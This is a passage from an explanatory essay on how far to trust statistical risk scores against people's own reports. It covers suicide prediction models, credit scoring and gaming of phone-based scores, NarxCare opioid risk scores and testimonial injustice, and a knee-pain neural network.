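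A clinician can check a denial by having a longer conversation with the patient. *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial* (Stumbo, Hooker and colleagues, 2025) describes how this would work in the psychiatric clinics of three American health systems. If the model flags a patient who denies suicidal thoughts on the usual questionnaire, the clinician goes on to a fuller assessment, as if the patient had said yes. The next step depends on that assessment and the clinician's judgment. The flag doesn't dictate any treatment, which matters because patients and clinicians had worried that such models could lead to coercion.

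A 1% risk seems a good enough reason to ask someone a few more questions, but a very poor reason to keep her in hospital against her will. The threshold also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Patients may not mind the questions. In interviews for *Patient expectations of and experiences with a suicide risk identification algorithm*, 42 of 62 patients initially reacted positively to the idea of predicting suicide risk from medical records.

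### Equally accurate models can disagree about one patient

A hospital usually has several models to choose from. Suppose Ana and Beth will attempt suicide, and Carol and Dee won't. One model ranks them, from highest risk to lowest, as Ana, Carol, Beth, Dee. Another ranks them as Beth, Carol, Ana, Dee. Four pairs match someone who will attempt suicide with someone who won't, and each model ranks the person who will attempt it higher in three of them, so both have an AUC of 0.75. If the hospital flags the top two people, it misses Beth with the first model and Ana with the second.

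Goklish and colleagues' results depend on a similar choice. The developers of their model had built two versions, a logistic regression (a weighted sum of risk factors, converted to a probability) and a random forest, both with an AUC of 0.83. Goklish and colleagues used the logistic regression because it is easier to interpret. That is a sensible reason, but it doesn't show which version is right about a patient whom only one would flag.

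Two scores with similar AUCs can flag very different visits. In the Vanderbilt data, the AUCs for the answers and the records differed by only 0.01 at 180 days. Yet of the 514 attempts in that period, 237 came after visits that ranked in the top tenth for risk only on the answers, and 73 after visits that ranked there only on the records. The cases identified only from the records more often involved people with no previous diagnostic code for suicidal thoughts or attempts (about 25%, compared with 7% of those identified only from the answers).

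The gap between 237 and 73 probably overstates how well the answers predict attempts. So many patients answered no to everything that their scores were almost tied, and in the 30-day analysis the "top tenth" by answers included about 24% of visits, compared with 11% for the records. A score that flags twice as many visits will usually catch more attempts.

A cutoff can create or remove a disagreement in the same way. In Goklish and colleagues' data, the model flagged about 6,170 visits with a negative screen under the looser cutoff, but only 995 under the stricter one. For the other roughly 5,200 visits, the patient and the model "disagreed" only if the hospital used the looser cutoff. An attempt or death followed about 0.6% of these visits. It would be better to give staff the estimated risk than the word "flagged", provided the estimate is well calibrated.

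If two equally accurate models disagree about a patient, their accuracy gives no reason to prefer the one that contradicts her. The hospital can average them, as Wilimitis and colleagues did with their two scores. It can also check how often the outcome occurred among earlier patients the models disagreed about. This is the same calculation as before, with a second model in place of the patient's answer. A flag that only one of the models raises is weaker evidence than a flag that both raise.

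### Whether acting on the alerts helps

Hayward and colleagues argue that nobody can predict suicide accurately enough to help with clinical decisions, and a review, *Suicide risk assessment*, reaches a similar conclusion about predictions for individuals. Seyedsalehi and Fazel reply in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* (2024) that critics rely too much on positive predictive value and on sorting people into "high" and "low" risk. They prefer that models estimate probabilities and that the level of risk that calls for action depend on the clinical setting.

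Goklish and colleagues make a similar point with mammography, where the positive predictive value can be as low as about 4% and most people accept the false alarms. But they acknowledge that decades of evidence show breast screening reduces deaths, and that there is no comparable evidence for suicide screening. An informative disagreement helps a patient only if the staff's response to it does some good.

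*Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial of whether clinicians respond to alerts from Vanderbilt's records model. The trial took place in neurology clinics, not all of which routinely screened patients. At 596 visits, the model estimated the patient's risk of a suicide attempt within 30 days at 2% or more. The clinician then saw either a pop-up alert or a small notice in the patient's file. Clinicians decided to assess suicide risk at 42% of visits with the pop-up and 4% of those with the notice. About half of those who decided to assess after a pop-up did not record an assessment.

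The trial can't show whether the alerts prevented any attempts, because every flagged patient's clinician got one kind of alert or the other. The hospital recorded no suicidal thoughts or attempts in either group over the following 30 days. The model's average prediction was a little over 3%, so if it had been well calibrated, about 19 of the 561 patients would have attempted suicide. Other hospitals may have treated some attempts, and the extra assessments may have prevented others, but a gap this large suggests that the scores were much too high for these clinics and that a neurology patient who disputed her 3% would have had a good case.

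The longest-running programme is REACH VET, in which the US Veterans Health Administration flags the 0.1% of patients at each facility with the highest predicted risk. Clinicians then review their care and contact them. *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* (McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) compared flagged patients with similar patients from before the programme and with patients just below the cutoff. The programme was associated with fewer documented suicide attempts and more new safety plans, but not with fewer deaths over six months.

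*The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk* (Dent, Cooper and McCarthy, 2025) extended the follow-up to two years and again found no association between the program and suicide deaths. The estimate is compatible with anything from a 32% reduction to a 24% increase. Dent and colleagues calculate that detecting a 10% difference over one year would take about 1.4 million patients. Neither study was randomized, so other differences between the groups could have hidden a benefit or produced the apparent fall in suicide attempts.

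Flagging so few people also limits what the programme can achieve. According to *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET*, the model missed 98.1% of deaths by suicide. Even if outreach had saved every flagged patient, those deaths would still have occurred.

Stumbo and colleagues designed their trial to provide the missing evidence. Clinics start using the model at different times, in random order, and the main outcome is suicide attempts per 1,000 visits before and after they start. The researchers will also count how many of the people the model identifies had missed or refused the usual questions, or had answered no. They expected to finish enrolling patients in July 2025.

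## Look for reasons to misreport and ways to mislead the model: credit scoring

Patients may hide suicidal thoughts out of shame or fear. A loan applicant has a simpler reason to shade an answer, since doing so may get her the loan. Lenders usually ask about her income, job and other debts, but checking each answer may cost more than a small loan earns. A credit score estimates the chance that she will fall behind on payments within a set period, which she can't simply assert. It usually uses records from a credit bureau, a company that collects data on how people have repaid.

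An incentive to lie doesn't affect every answer equally. Suppose 12 of 100 loan applicants will default, and 28 of the 100 have debts that no credit bureau has on record, including 8 of the 12 who will default. The lender asks applicants about such debts. If everyone is honest, 8 of the 28 who say yes will default (29%), as will 4 of the 72 who say no (6%). Now suppose half of the people with unrecorded debts deny them, including 4 of the 8 who will default. The default rate among those who say yes is still 29% (4 of 14), but the rate among those who say no rises to 9% (8 of 86).

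Because some applicants with debts deny them, the lender learns less from a "no" but as much as before from a "yes". An applicant who admits a debt is worth believing because the admission hurts her application. If everyone with debts denied them, a "no" would leave the estimated risk at 12%, where it was before the lender asked. "I will repay" is almost as uninformative, since nearly every applicant says it. Still, 72 of the 86 applicants who denied having debts were telling the truth, so a motive to lie is a reason to check an applicant's answer but doesn't show that she lied.

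### Overstated incomes before 2008

The American housing boom of the 2000s shows how much the reliability of people's answers can change. Mian and Sufi (2015) measured income overstatement in *Fraudulent Income Overstatement on Mortgage Applications during the Credit Expansion*. For each zip code, they took the growth from 2002 to 2005 in the incomes that home buyers stated on mortgage applications and subtracted the growth in incomes reported to the IRS. If stated incomes rose by 30% and incomes reported to the IRS rose by 10%, the overstatement was 20 percentage points. People also have a reason to underreport their income to the IRS, but misreporting by a constant proportion doesn't affect growth rates.

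The gap was largest in poor areas with low credit scores, where mortgage lending was growing fastest. Mian and Sufi conclude that it probably reflects fraud. Equitable Growth's *Mortgage fraud, income growth, and credit supply* reports that the credit scores of households moving into these areas fell over the period, which is evidence against the innocent explanation that richer people were moving in.

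Chicago Booth's *How fraud fueled the housing boom and increased poverty* reports that an area's growth in stated income and its growth in actual income generally moved together from 1991 to 2007. The exception was nonconforming loans, which typically went to borrowers who didn't have to meet the stricter requirements for government-backed mortgages. For those loans, the correlation was zero between 2002 and 2005, so growth in stated income was no longer a guide to growth in actual income. Areas with large overstatements of income later had high default rates.

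These figures describe areas, so we can't tell from them which applicants lied, or even whether it was the applicants who lied. Press reports blamed brokers for some of the false figures. Equitable Growth cites a study that found some incorrect data in 30% of the private-label mortgages (a kind of nonconforming loan) it examined, and none in the other 70%.

### Predicting default from behaviour

Some lenders look for information applicants reveal unintentionally. Berg, Burg and colleagues (2018), in *On the Rise of FinTechs*, analysed 270,399 purchases from a German online furniture shop that ships goods before collecting payment. A purchase counted as a default if the customer ignored three reminders and the shop passed the claim to a debt collector, about three and a half months after the order. The shop had credit bureau scores for most customers and recorded ten details of each visit,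 including device type, email provider and time of day.

Among customers with a bureau score, 0.9% defaulted. The rate was 1.1% for orders placed on iOS, 1.8% for Android, 2.0% for orders placed at night and 5.1% for customers who mistyped their email address. Berg and colleagues think that such details partly reflect income and self-control. These details also reveal some deception. Fraud accounted for 10% to 15% of defaults, and fraudsters often invent email addresses with consecutive numbers. Still, about 95% of the customers who mistyped their address paid.

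*Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Credit Repayment* (Björkegren and Grissen, 2017) studies 7,068 customers whom a South American telecom company had moved from prepaid plans to monthly bills. Of these customers, 11% fell more than 15 days behind. Björkegren and Grissen computed about 5,500 indicators, such as how erratic a person's usage was, from the timing, length and location of each customer's earlier calls and texts.

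| Customers | Default rate | AUC, bureau records | AUC, behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| German shop, with a bureau score (254,808 purchases) | 0.9% | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| German shop, no bureau score (15,591 purchases) | 2.5% | None | 0.72 |
| Telecom, with a bureau file (85% of customers) | 11% across both telecom groups | 0.51 to 0.57 | 0.61 to 0.76 |
| Telecom, no bureau file (15%) | See above | None | 0.63 to 0.77 |

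The shop's behavioural data predicted about as well as the bureau score, with both reaching an AUC of 0.68 on purchases that Berg and colleagues had not used to fit the model. The two scores were almost unrelated (r was about 0.1), so combining them raised the AUC to 0.74. In the telecom study, the bureau records were easy to outperform because only 59% of customers had an account that any company was currently reporting.

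When telecom customers were ranked by their phone records, the riskiest fifth were 2.8 times as likely to default as the safest fifth. Overall, 11% defaulted, so the rate in the riskiest fifth can't have been much above 23%, assuming the middle three fifths were no safer than the safest fifth. That means more than three quarters of the people with the worst scores paid their bills.

Neither study asked customers how likely they were to pay, so neither shows that the records would beat the customers' own forecasts.

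### Scoring what applicants say

An applicant's own answers can also predict repayment if the lender doesn't take them at face value. The Entrepreneurial Finance Lab (EFL), a credit-scoring company that also worked on the telecom study, designed psychometric tests for people with little or no credit history. The tests are meant to measure traits such as willingness to repay from the applicant's answers.

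In *Psychometrics as a Tool to Improve Credit Information*, Arráiz, Bruhn and Stucchi compared small-business owners in Peru who were offered loans based on traditional scoring with others who were offered loans based on EFL's test. Among owners with a credit history, using the test as a second check reduced the risk of the loans. A World Bank summary of the research adds that the lender could use the test to lend to owners with no credit history without taking on extra risk.

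*Improving Credit Risk Analysis with Psychometrics in Peru* reports a Gini coefficient of 20% to 40% for a scorecard of this kind. In credit scoring the Gini is twice the AUC, minus 1, so the AUC was between 0.60 and 0.70, not far from that of the behavioural models. Business owners whom such a scorecard rejects are up to four times as likely to default as those it accepts. The developers of the scorecard had used data from other countries, so these results can't come from fitting it to the Peruvian applicants.

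Loan applicants taking such a test have good reason to give the answers they think a lender likes. The test can still work, because the lender scores each answer by how well past borrowers who gave it repaid their loans. A question about being organised gets no weight if good and bad payers all claim to be, while a question they answer differently gets some, whether or not the answers are true. The test stops working once applicants find out which answers score well.

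### Changing behaviour to suit the score

Behavioural data have the same weakness. Berg and colleagues point out that some of their signals, such as owning the newest phone, are expensive to fake, and that faking others would require new habits. But typing one's name with a capital letter is easy, and customers who used only lower case were more than twice as likely to default. If shoppers learned this, the signal would soon stop predicting default.

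In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight measured this kind of faking in a field experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Participants installed an app that recorded how they used their phones, as lending apps in Kenya do. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app paid cash based on its guesses about characteristics such as income or intelligence. The researchers had their own measures of these.

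In the first weeks, when nobody had a reason to change anything, the researchers studied the data to learn how high earners used their phones. The resulting rule started from a payment of about $3 a week, added 0.625 cents for each call made and 0.065 cents for each text received, and subtracted 0.395 cents for each text sent.

Next, the researchers paid people to change one behaviour at a time, to see how hard each was to change. They assumed that the effort of changing a behaviour by d actions a week costs a person ½ × c × d², where c is larger for behaviours that are harder to change. Someone who earns w cents per action does best by choosing d = w / c. A 2026 appendix to the study, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight's *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, puts c at about 0.035 for sending texts and 0.48 for making calls. A typical person trying to look rich should therefore make these changes:

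- Texts sent: 0.395 / 0.035, or about 11 fewer a week
- Calls made: 0.625 / 0.48, or about 1.3 more a week

Texting is the weak point of the rule, because people can easily send fewer texts without earning any more.

In the last stage, the app offered participants up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings (about $10) if it guessed that they were high earners. Those who also saw the formula sent about 16 fewer texts a week than usual and made about 12 more calls, though both estimates are too imprecise to rule out no change. Those who saw only the offer seem to have guessed the formula wrong, sending more texts and making fewer calls, but these estimates are just as imprecise. The pattern is clearer across all the characteristics tested, where 75% of the estimated changes went in the rewarded direction when people saw the formula, compared with 39% when they didn't (Björkegren et al., 2025).

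Björkegren and colleagues measured the rules' accuracy by the typical gap between what the app paid and what it would have paid based on people's true characteristics. They report this error for all the characteristics together. They also built a second set of rules that rely less on easily faked behaviours. The new rule for income cut the penalty for each text sent from 0.395 to 0.107 cents and did not count texts received.

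| Rule | Error when secret | Error when participants saw the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Designed to resist faking | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Showing people the standard formula increased the error by 23%. A lender that switched to the robust rules when it published its formula would see an increase of only 9%. (For income alone, the difference between the two published rules was not statistically significant.)

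A real lender would face different conditions. The phone data predicted income poorly, accounting for about 2% to 3% of the variation. The researchers limited each formula to three behaviours and had discussed with participants how to change them. Lenders may use thousands of indicators and keep them secret. But a loan can be worth far more than $10, and secret indicators can leak. Björkegren and colleagues describe a fraudster who spent months testing a lender's system with 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in one day and vanished.

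Some people who change their behaviour to suit a score aren't faking anything. In a survey in Kenya and Tanzania, one of the top five reasons people gave for saving money in digital accounts was to qualify for a larger loan. A woman who saves more for this reason really does have more savings, and may be better able to repay.

Gaming by other people matters in a dispute even if the person in it hasn't gamed the model. The model's record of accuracy may date from a time when nobody knew what it measured, and the model may be less accurate now. Honest applicants can also lose out. If other people learn to send fewer texts, a woman who still texts as much as ever will drop in the ranking.

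### The applicants who never get to repay

A lender finds out who repays only among the people it lends to, which Björkegren and Grissen call the "missing labels" problem. As a result, it almost never learns that it rejected someone who would have repaid.

Suppose a lender rejects everyone with an estimated risk of default above 15%, including 100 applicants whose estimate is 30%. All 100 said they would repay. If the estimate is well calibrated, 70 of them would have repaid. If the model is badly wrong and their true risk is 10%, 90 would have. In both cases, the lender's files two years later contain 100 rejections and no repayment outcomes.

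Meanwhile, the lender gathers evidence against taking people at their word. Suppose it lends to 1,000 other applicants, and 80 of them default after saying they would repay. A manager who reads the files will find 80 statements that turned out false, but nobody whom the model wrongly turned away. Retraining the model on these files won't correct its estimate for the 100, because the files contain no outcomes for people like them.

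To find out, the lender has to give some of them loans. Ten loans would be too few, since even if the true risk is 30%, there is a 15% chance of at most one default. Lending to all 100 would give a fairly clear answer, with around 30 defaults if the model is right and around 10 if the true risk is 10%. If each repaid loan earns $100 and each default costs $600, the lender should expect to lose $11,000 in the first case (70 × $100 − 30 × $600) and make $3,000 in the second, so few lenders will want to run this test often.

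The South American telecom company similarly accepted people with good, bad and no credit histories, as long as they used their phones enough, to learn how risky different customers were. Björkegren and Grissen could therefore work out what would have happened under stricter rules. Among customers with a credit history, the safer half according to the bureau had a default rate of 9.7%, compared with 8.3% for the safer half according to the phone records. Customers with no credit history who met the same phone-based standard defaulted only 6.6% of the time. A company that required a credit history would have rejected these customers without finding out that this was a mistake.

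The German shop, by contrast, screened out customers with a predicted default rate above 10%, so Berg and colleagues' data can't show how many of them would have paid.

### Who gains, and which mistakes come to light

A borrower gains if the lender believes her inflated income, and so does a broker who earns a commission on the loan. The people who sell a model, use it or are scored by it also have interests, though the model itself has none. A company that sells credit scores makes money when lenders think the scores are accurate. (Grissen worked for EFL while it was collecting the telecom data.) A lender that charges riskier customers more can profit from a score that overstates a customer's risk, as long as the customer accepts the loan and repays it. Applicants who know how to game the score gain when it understates their risk.

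Some of these errors are easier to discover than others. A lender can catch an inflated income by checking a payslip before paying out any money. If a risk score is too low, the error may show up later when the borrower defaults. If the score is too high but the lender makes the loan anyway, there will be some evidence of the error, because fewer borrowers with that score will default than predicted. If the lender rejects the applicant, there is usually no evidence that the score was wrong.

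If the borrower says she earns $4,000 a month, the lender can ask for a payslip and doesn't need to judge her character. If she says the model is wrong about her, she has an obvious motive to say so even if it's right. But the lender can't answer that its model has never been wrong about anyone it rejected. Those people never got the loan, so its files would look the same even if most of them would have repaid.

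## Check whether the person is being disbelieved unfairly: pain and opioid risk scores

A patient who says her back hurts can't prove it the way a borrower can prove her income with a payslip, because no measure of pain is fully independent of what the patient says. An X-ray can support her report by revealing a fracture. But some people with badly damaged joints feel little pain, and others with nearly normal X-rays feel a great deal. A pain questionnaire only records her own account in more detail.

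Doctors still have to decide how far to believe her, and they don't believe all patients equally. Pozzi (2023), in *Testimonial injustice in medical machine learning*, cites evidence that women's pain is underestimated more often than men's, and that Black patients often get too little treatment because of false beliefs about how much pain they can endure. Opioids, which are strong painkillers, make the decision harder because an overdose can kill and someone addicted to them has a motive to exaggerate. In the United States, many doctors and pharmacists therefore see a computed risk score alongside the patient's account.

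### What the scores measure

The most widely used system is NarxCare, which Bamboo Health sells. According to the company's *NarxCare® Frequently Asked Questions*, more than 20 states and five of the six major pharmacy retailers use it. It draws on prescription drug monitoring programs, the state databases in which pharmacies record the controlled drugs they dispense.

NarxCare contains two kinds of score. A *Narx Score* summarises a patient's exposure to one type of drug, compared with other people in the state's database. Bamboo Health's *NarxCare Application Overview* (2023) works through an example for opioids. The software ranks a patient from 0 to 99 on five measures: prescribers (77), pharmacies (61), opioid dose (84), sedative dose (0) and overlapping prescriptions (57). It then takes a weighted average, in which the opioid dose counts three times and overlaps count twice:

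(77 + 61 + 3 × 84 + 0 + 2 × 57) / 8 = 63

The patient has two active opioid prescriptions, so the software adds a 2 at the end and displays 632. Only about 1% of patients score 600 or more.

A Narx Score can be above zero even for a drug the patient has never received. Another of the company's examples is a woman who takes only sedatives but has an opioid score of 30. The company intends the score to remind doctors that combining the two drugs is dangerous. If she says she has never taken opioids, her prescription records support that, but a doctor who glanced at the score might think she has.

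The *Overdose Risk Score*, also a number from 000 to 999, compares a patient's records with those of people who died of accidental overdoses. Bamboo Health's *NarxCare User Manual* (2024) lists ten inputs. Past treatment with medication for opioid addiction accounts for 30% of the weight. Past-year "high-risk" prescriptions, such as OxyContin or fentanyl patches, account for 19%, being male for 16%, and the number of pharmacies used for 10%.

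None of these inputs measures pain, and the databases don't show how patients use the drugs they pick up. A high score is therefore compatible with both "I am in severe pain" and "I take my tablets as prescribed". In 2023 Bamboo Health called the score an indicator of the likelihood of an accidental overdose death, but it now says that the score "does not predict" whether a patient will die of an overdose.

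### How accurate the overdose score is

Bamboo Health trained the score on records from a Midwestern state, covering about 5,000 people who died of overdoses between 2013 and 2016 and about 500,000 patients who didn't. It then tested the score on about 400 deaths and 32,000 other patients from another state between 2017 and 2023. The table gives the odds of an overdose death in each band of scores, relative to the lowest band.

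| Score | Training state | Second state |
|---|---|---|
| 000–199 | 1 | 1 |
| 200–299 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| 300–399 | 14.3 | 3.8 |
| 400–499 | 64.3 | 4.7 |
| 500 and over | 182 to 841 | 4.8 |

In the second state, a patient with a score above 500 was at only slightly more risk than one with a score in the 200s. The published counts imply an AUC of about 0.84 in the training state and 0.58 in the second, if everyone in the same band counts as tied. Models usually do better on the data used to fit them. The causes of overdose had also changed. Bamboo Health, describing the score's previous version, points out that illegal opioids, which the databases don't record, had become a much larger cause of death by the time of the second sample.

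The company's headline figures for the second state look much better, with a sensitivity of 75% and a positive predictive value of 73%, but they are hard to reconcile with its own counts. By those counts, a cutoff of 300 flags 75% of the people who died but also 64% of those who didn't, and the manual gives that second share as 27%. The counts and the manual's figures could both be right only if most of the deaths in the 300s were near the top of that band. A positive predictive value of 73% would also require about half the sample to have died, but only 1.3% did. Of the roughly 1,730 people who scored 500 or more, 30 died, or 1.7%.

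The same problem affects an outside attempt to check the earlier version. In *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring and the need for transparent AI regulation*, Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the model from its published inputs. Their versions had positive predictive values of 1% to 32%, far below the 75% that Bamboo Health had reported. But that 75% also fits a sample in which half the people died. Wang and colleagues had to predict addiction treatment and opioid-related diagnoses instead of overdose deaths, and their outcome occurred in about 1% of patients in one dataset and about 11% in the other. In such groups, a score with Bamboo Health's reported sensitivity (57%) and specificity (81%) would have positive predictive values of about 3% and 27%. The original score would therefore have produced roughly the same low figures, so they don't show that the company left something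 out of its description.

Some evidence supports the scores. *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms* (McElfresh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes three public studies, from Ohio, Indiana and Michigan, in which the scores were somewhat predictive and did about as well as simpler lists of warning signs. Bamboo Health (2022) promotes a study of 1,523 people at pharmacies in Ohio and Indiana. The lead researcher calls the Narx Score a useful screening tool for opioid misuse. The study checked the scores against patients' own answers to a World Health Organization questionnaire about substance use. If such answers are good enough to validate the score, a high score is a weak reason to dismiss what a patient says about her drug use. However, people may be franker with researchers than with someone who controls their prescription.

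McElfresh and colleagues mainly object that, as of 2023, nobody had tested whether using NarxCare reduces overdoses or otherwise helps patients. They contrast NarxCare with STORM, a risk model that the Veterans Health Administration evaluated in randomized studies. STORM also suggests ways to make a patient's treatment safer.

Other scores have different weaknesses. In *External validation of Epic's Risk of Opioid Abuse and Overdose Model*, Hooker, Rossom and colleagues (2026) used data from 704,764 patients to test a score built into widely used medical records software. The score ranked patients by risk well (AUC 0.815), but it flagged only 185 of the 2,362 who went on to have an overdose or a diagnosis of opioid addiction, according to Pain News Network's *Researchers Say Opioid Risk Tool Has ‘Too Many False Alarms’*.

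### Patients turned away

Pozzi's main example is Kathryn, whom a hospital discharged in July 2020 while she was still unwell. A member of staff told her she might not realise how high some of the risk scores in her chart were. Pharmacies then refused to serve her. She knew she had never misused drugs, but saying so made no difference. Maia Szalavitz, who reported the case in *Wired* in 2021, gives a likely explanation for the scores. Vets had prescribed controlled drugs for Kathryn's dogs, and the database listed them under her name.

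Pozzi also cites interviews in which clinicians said that when a new patient's database record looks worrying, they decline to prescribe unless the condition is acute and they can verify it, which rules out most chronic pain. In Axios' *FDA weighs when software becomes a medical device* (2023), an advocate for pain patients says that providers keep turning these patients away. Such accounts show that refusals happen, but not how common they are or how many of these patients would have got a prescription without the score.

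Bamboo Health tells users never to treat its scores as the sole reason for refusing a drug. But according to McElfresh and colleagues, its user guides recommended particular actions for particular score ranges.

In 2023 a nonprofit, the Center for U.S. Policy, asked the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to declare NarxCare a misbranded medical device. Anson reports in *Petition Asks FDA to Take NarxCare Off the Market* that the agency rejected the petition that July on procedural grounds. According to Inside Health Policy, the agency said it would look into the matter anyway. Bamboo Health says NarxCare is exempt from FDA regulation because it doesn't make clinical recommendations. In *Dosing Discrimination* (2022), the legal scholar Jennifer Oliva argues that the FDA has the authority to regulate such scores and should use it.

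Wang and colleagues report that, as of February 2026, NarxCare still did not have to pass an FDA review before sale. They add that FDA guidance treats software that gives a risk score for a disease as a medical device. It may therefore matter legally whether the Overdose Risk Score predicts anything.

### When disbelief is an injustice

The philosopher Miranda Fricker introduced the term *testimonial injustice* in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007). A speaker suffers it when a listener believes her less than he should because of prejudice about the kind of person she is. A doctor commits it if he doubts a woman's pain because he thinks women exaggerate. He does not commit it if he doubts her because she has given him three incompatible accounts of the same injury, even if he turns out to be wrong.

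The patient may go without treatment, but Fricker thinks the disbelief also harms her in a second way. To explain it, Fricker uses a distinction from Edward Craig's *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990) between informants, who tell us things, and sources of information, from which we work things out. A doctor who watches a patient limp uses her as a source of information. When he asks where it hurts and relies on her answer, he treats her as an informant. Good doctors do both. The lender who used psychometric tests treated applicants only as sources, since it didn't care whether their answers were true. In Fricker's view, testimonial injustice demotes someone from informant to mere source. The patient's prescriptions still supply data about her, but nobody takes her word for why she used four pharmacies.

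Pozzi argues that automated opioid scores produce this kind of injustice. When a patient's pain has no visible cause, a doctor must rely mostly on her report and looks for signs that she is trustworthy. Fricker calls these signs "markers of trustworthiness". Her example is being a gentleman in seventeenth-century England, which counted in a speaker's favour regardless of what he knew. Pozzi thinks doctors now use the risk score as such a marker, although it reflects correlations across a population and further disadvantages patients who are already disadvantaged. Colleagues can notice and correct a doctor's prejudice, but a score follows the patient between clinics, and she has little chance of contesting it.

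### Discounting a report on good evidence

In a commentary on Pozzi's paper, Thomas Burns describes a prescriber whose patient denies misusing opioids but has a high risk score. The obvious objection to Pozzi is that doubting the denial because of good evidence isn't prejudice. Pozzi accepts this principle, writing that doctors may disregard a patient's testimony if they have valid reasons. The dispute is therefore about whether the score is a valid reason.

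Pozzi's objection to applying population figures to individuals can't settle this, because it would apply to every prediction, including the one Grove and Meehl's prisoner needs to choose a revolver. A better question is how much a high score should change a doctor's mind.

Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 10% chance that a patient is misusing opioids, and suppose, generously, that the score is as informative about misuse as it is about overdose deaths. In Bamboo Health's training data, 35% of the people who died had scores of 500 or more, compared with 2.5% of those who didn't. Scores that high were 14 times as common among the deaths, so one of them should raise the doctor's estimate from 10% to about 61%. In the second state, the figures were 7.5% and 5.4%, and the estimate should rise only to about 13%. (The manual's headline figures for that state would raise it to 24%.)

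The reply is therefore right in principle, and it would justify a good deal of doubt about what a patient says about her drug use if the score worked everywhere as it did on its training data. On the second state's counts, though, her score gives a doctor almost no reason to stop believing her. The score isn't evidence about her pain at all, since someone in agony may also be at high risk of an overdose. When both are true, the doctor has reason to prescribe carefully and perhaps to supply naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses.

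Such a mistake may not be testimonial injustice in Fricker's sense, because a doctor may trust numbers too much without being prejudiced against the patient. But prejudice can enter through the score's inputs or through how doctors react to them. Past treatment for addiction, for example, carries the most weight in the score and is also a common reason for distrusting people.

Some of Pozzi's evidence about the inputs is weak. Pozzi's paper and a companion paper, *Automated opioid risk scores* (2023), follow Oliva in listing criminal history, past sexual abuse and the distance a patient travels among the factors. Bamboo Health denies ever using criminal or sexual assault history, and none of the three factors appears in its published lists. Pozzi's point about patients with complex illnesses is stronger, because they tend to see several specialists and having more prescribers raises a Narx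 Score.

### A model trained on patients' own pain reports

A model can also give doctors a reason to believe patients more. In 2021, researchers at Stanford, Harvard, the University of Chicago and Berkeley published a study of 4,172 Americans who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. Black patients reported knee pain 10.6 points worse than other patients did on a standard questionnaire, a gap of about two thirds of a standard deviation. Radiologists' usual grading of the X-rays accounted for only 9% of this gap. Earlier researchers had seen similar results and tended to blame causes outside the knee, such as stress.

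The usual grading system was developed decades ago in white British populations, so it could have missed damage that matters to other patients. To check, the researchers trained a neural network to predict each patient's reported pain from the X-ray alone. They used 25,049 images from 2,877 patients for training and tested the network on 1,295 others. The table gives the share of each gap in pain that the two measures accounted for.

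| Gap in reported pain | Radiologists' grade | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 9% | 43% |
| Lower and higher income | 16% | 32% |
| Without and with a college degree | 8% | 30% |

Relying on the radiologists' grade means attributing any pain it can't explain to something other than the knee. The network was trained to predict the patients' own reports of pain, so it could learn from anything in the images that correlated with pain. If Black patients had simply been describing the same knees in stronger terms, the network could have explained the gap in reported pain only by detecting race from the X-rays. The researchers checked for this and found that the network's predictions also tracked pain better than the radiologists' grade did among patients of the same race.

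The network explained more of the racial gap when it learned from Black patients' reports too. When the researchers removed all Black patients from the training data, it explained 2.3 times as much of the gap as the radiologists' grade did. With equally large but diverse training sets, it explained 4.9 times as much on average. Replacing the grade with the network's measure of damage could affect treatment, because patients with worse grades are more likely to get a knee replacement. Under a hypothetical rule that required severe pain and severe damage, the change would have doubled the share of Black patients' knees that qualified, from 11% to 22%.

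The network is much less useful for judging one patient. Its predictions accounted for 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the usual grade. If a clinic told a woman her knee couldn't hurt that much because the network predicted mild pain, it would be repeating the old mistake with a slightly better measure. The researchers couldn't tell which features of the knee the network relied on, and they say the findings need testing in other groups of patients.

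### Before discounting a report

Some of a score's inputs may result from earlier disbelief. Suppose a pharmacy stops filling a woman's prescriptions because of her score, and she has to use three others within two months. In Bamboo Health's example tables, using one pharmacy in that time counts as 25 out of 99, and using four counts as 78. The refusal has raised her score, and the next pharmacist will see a woman who goes from pharmacy to pharmacy. A doctor can check for this by opening the list of prescriptions behind the score and asking her about it. Bamboo Health says that very different patterns can produce the same score, and mentions patients whose clinic gives them a different prescriber at each visit.

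Seeing the score before hearing the patient may also bias the doctor. Bamboo Health encourages doctors to look at Narx Scores early in a visit, and many record systems display them next to the patient's pulse and blood pressure. A doctor who has just read "671" may think a patient's ordinary account of back pain sounds rehearsed. He can avoid this by writing down her account and his own assessment before he looks at the score. He should still check the database before prescribing, because it may show a dangerous combination of drugs that she forgot to mention.

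A doctor who doubts a patient's report may not notice that he would have believed it from someone else. A hospital can test for this by giving its clinicians written cases that are identical except for the patient's sex or race, much as Nisbett and Bellows varied the details in a job applicant's file. If the clinicians believe one version more often than another, the medical evidence can't be the reason. The risk score also needs to be tested for differences between groups. McElfresh and colleagues found no public analysis of how well NarxCare works for different groups, and STORM's developers found that their model was less accurate for veterans who were older, female or not white. A high score can therefore be weaker evidence for some patients than for others.

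## Separate predictions from decisions: promises and authority over one's own mind

Better data and more testing could fix many of the faults in today's risk scores. Suppose developers went much further and built a model that was never wrong about what anyone would do. Some people in the technology industry expect something close to this. *Better than they know themselves?* (Razinsky, 2023) quotes Ray Kurzweil's forecast that Google will know you better than your partner does, and perhaps better than you know yourself. A borrower who disagreed with a model that accurate about what she would do would always be wrong, though she might still disagree with it about something other than the prediction.

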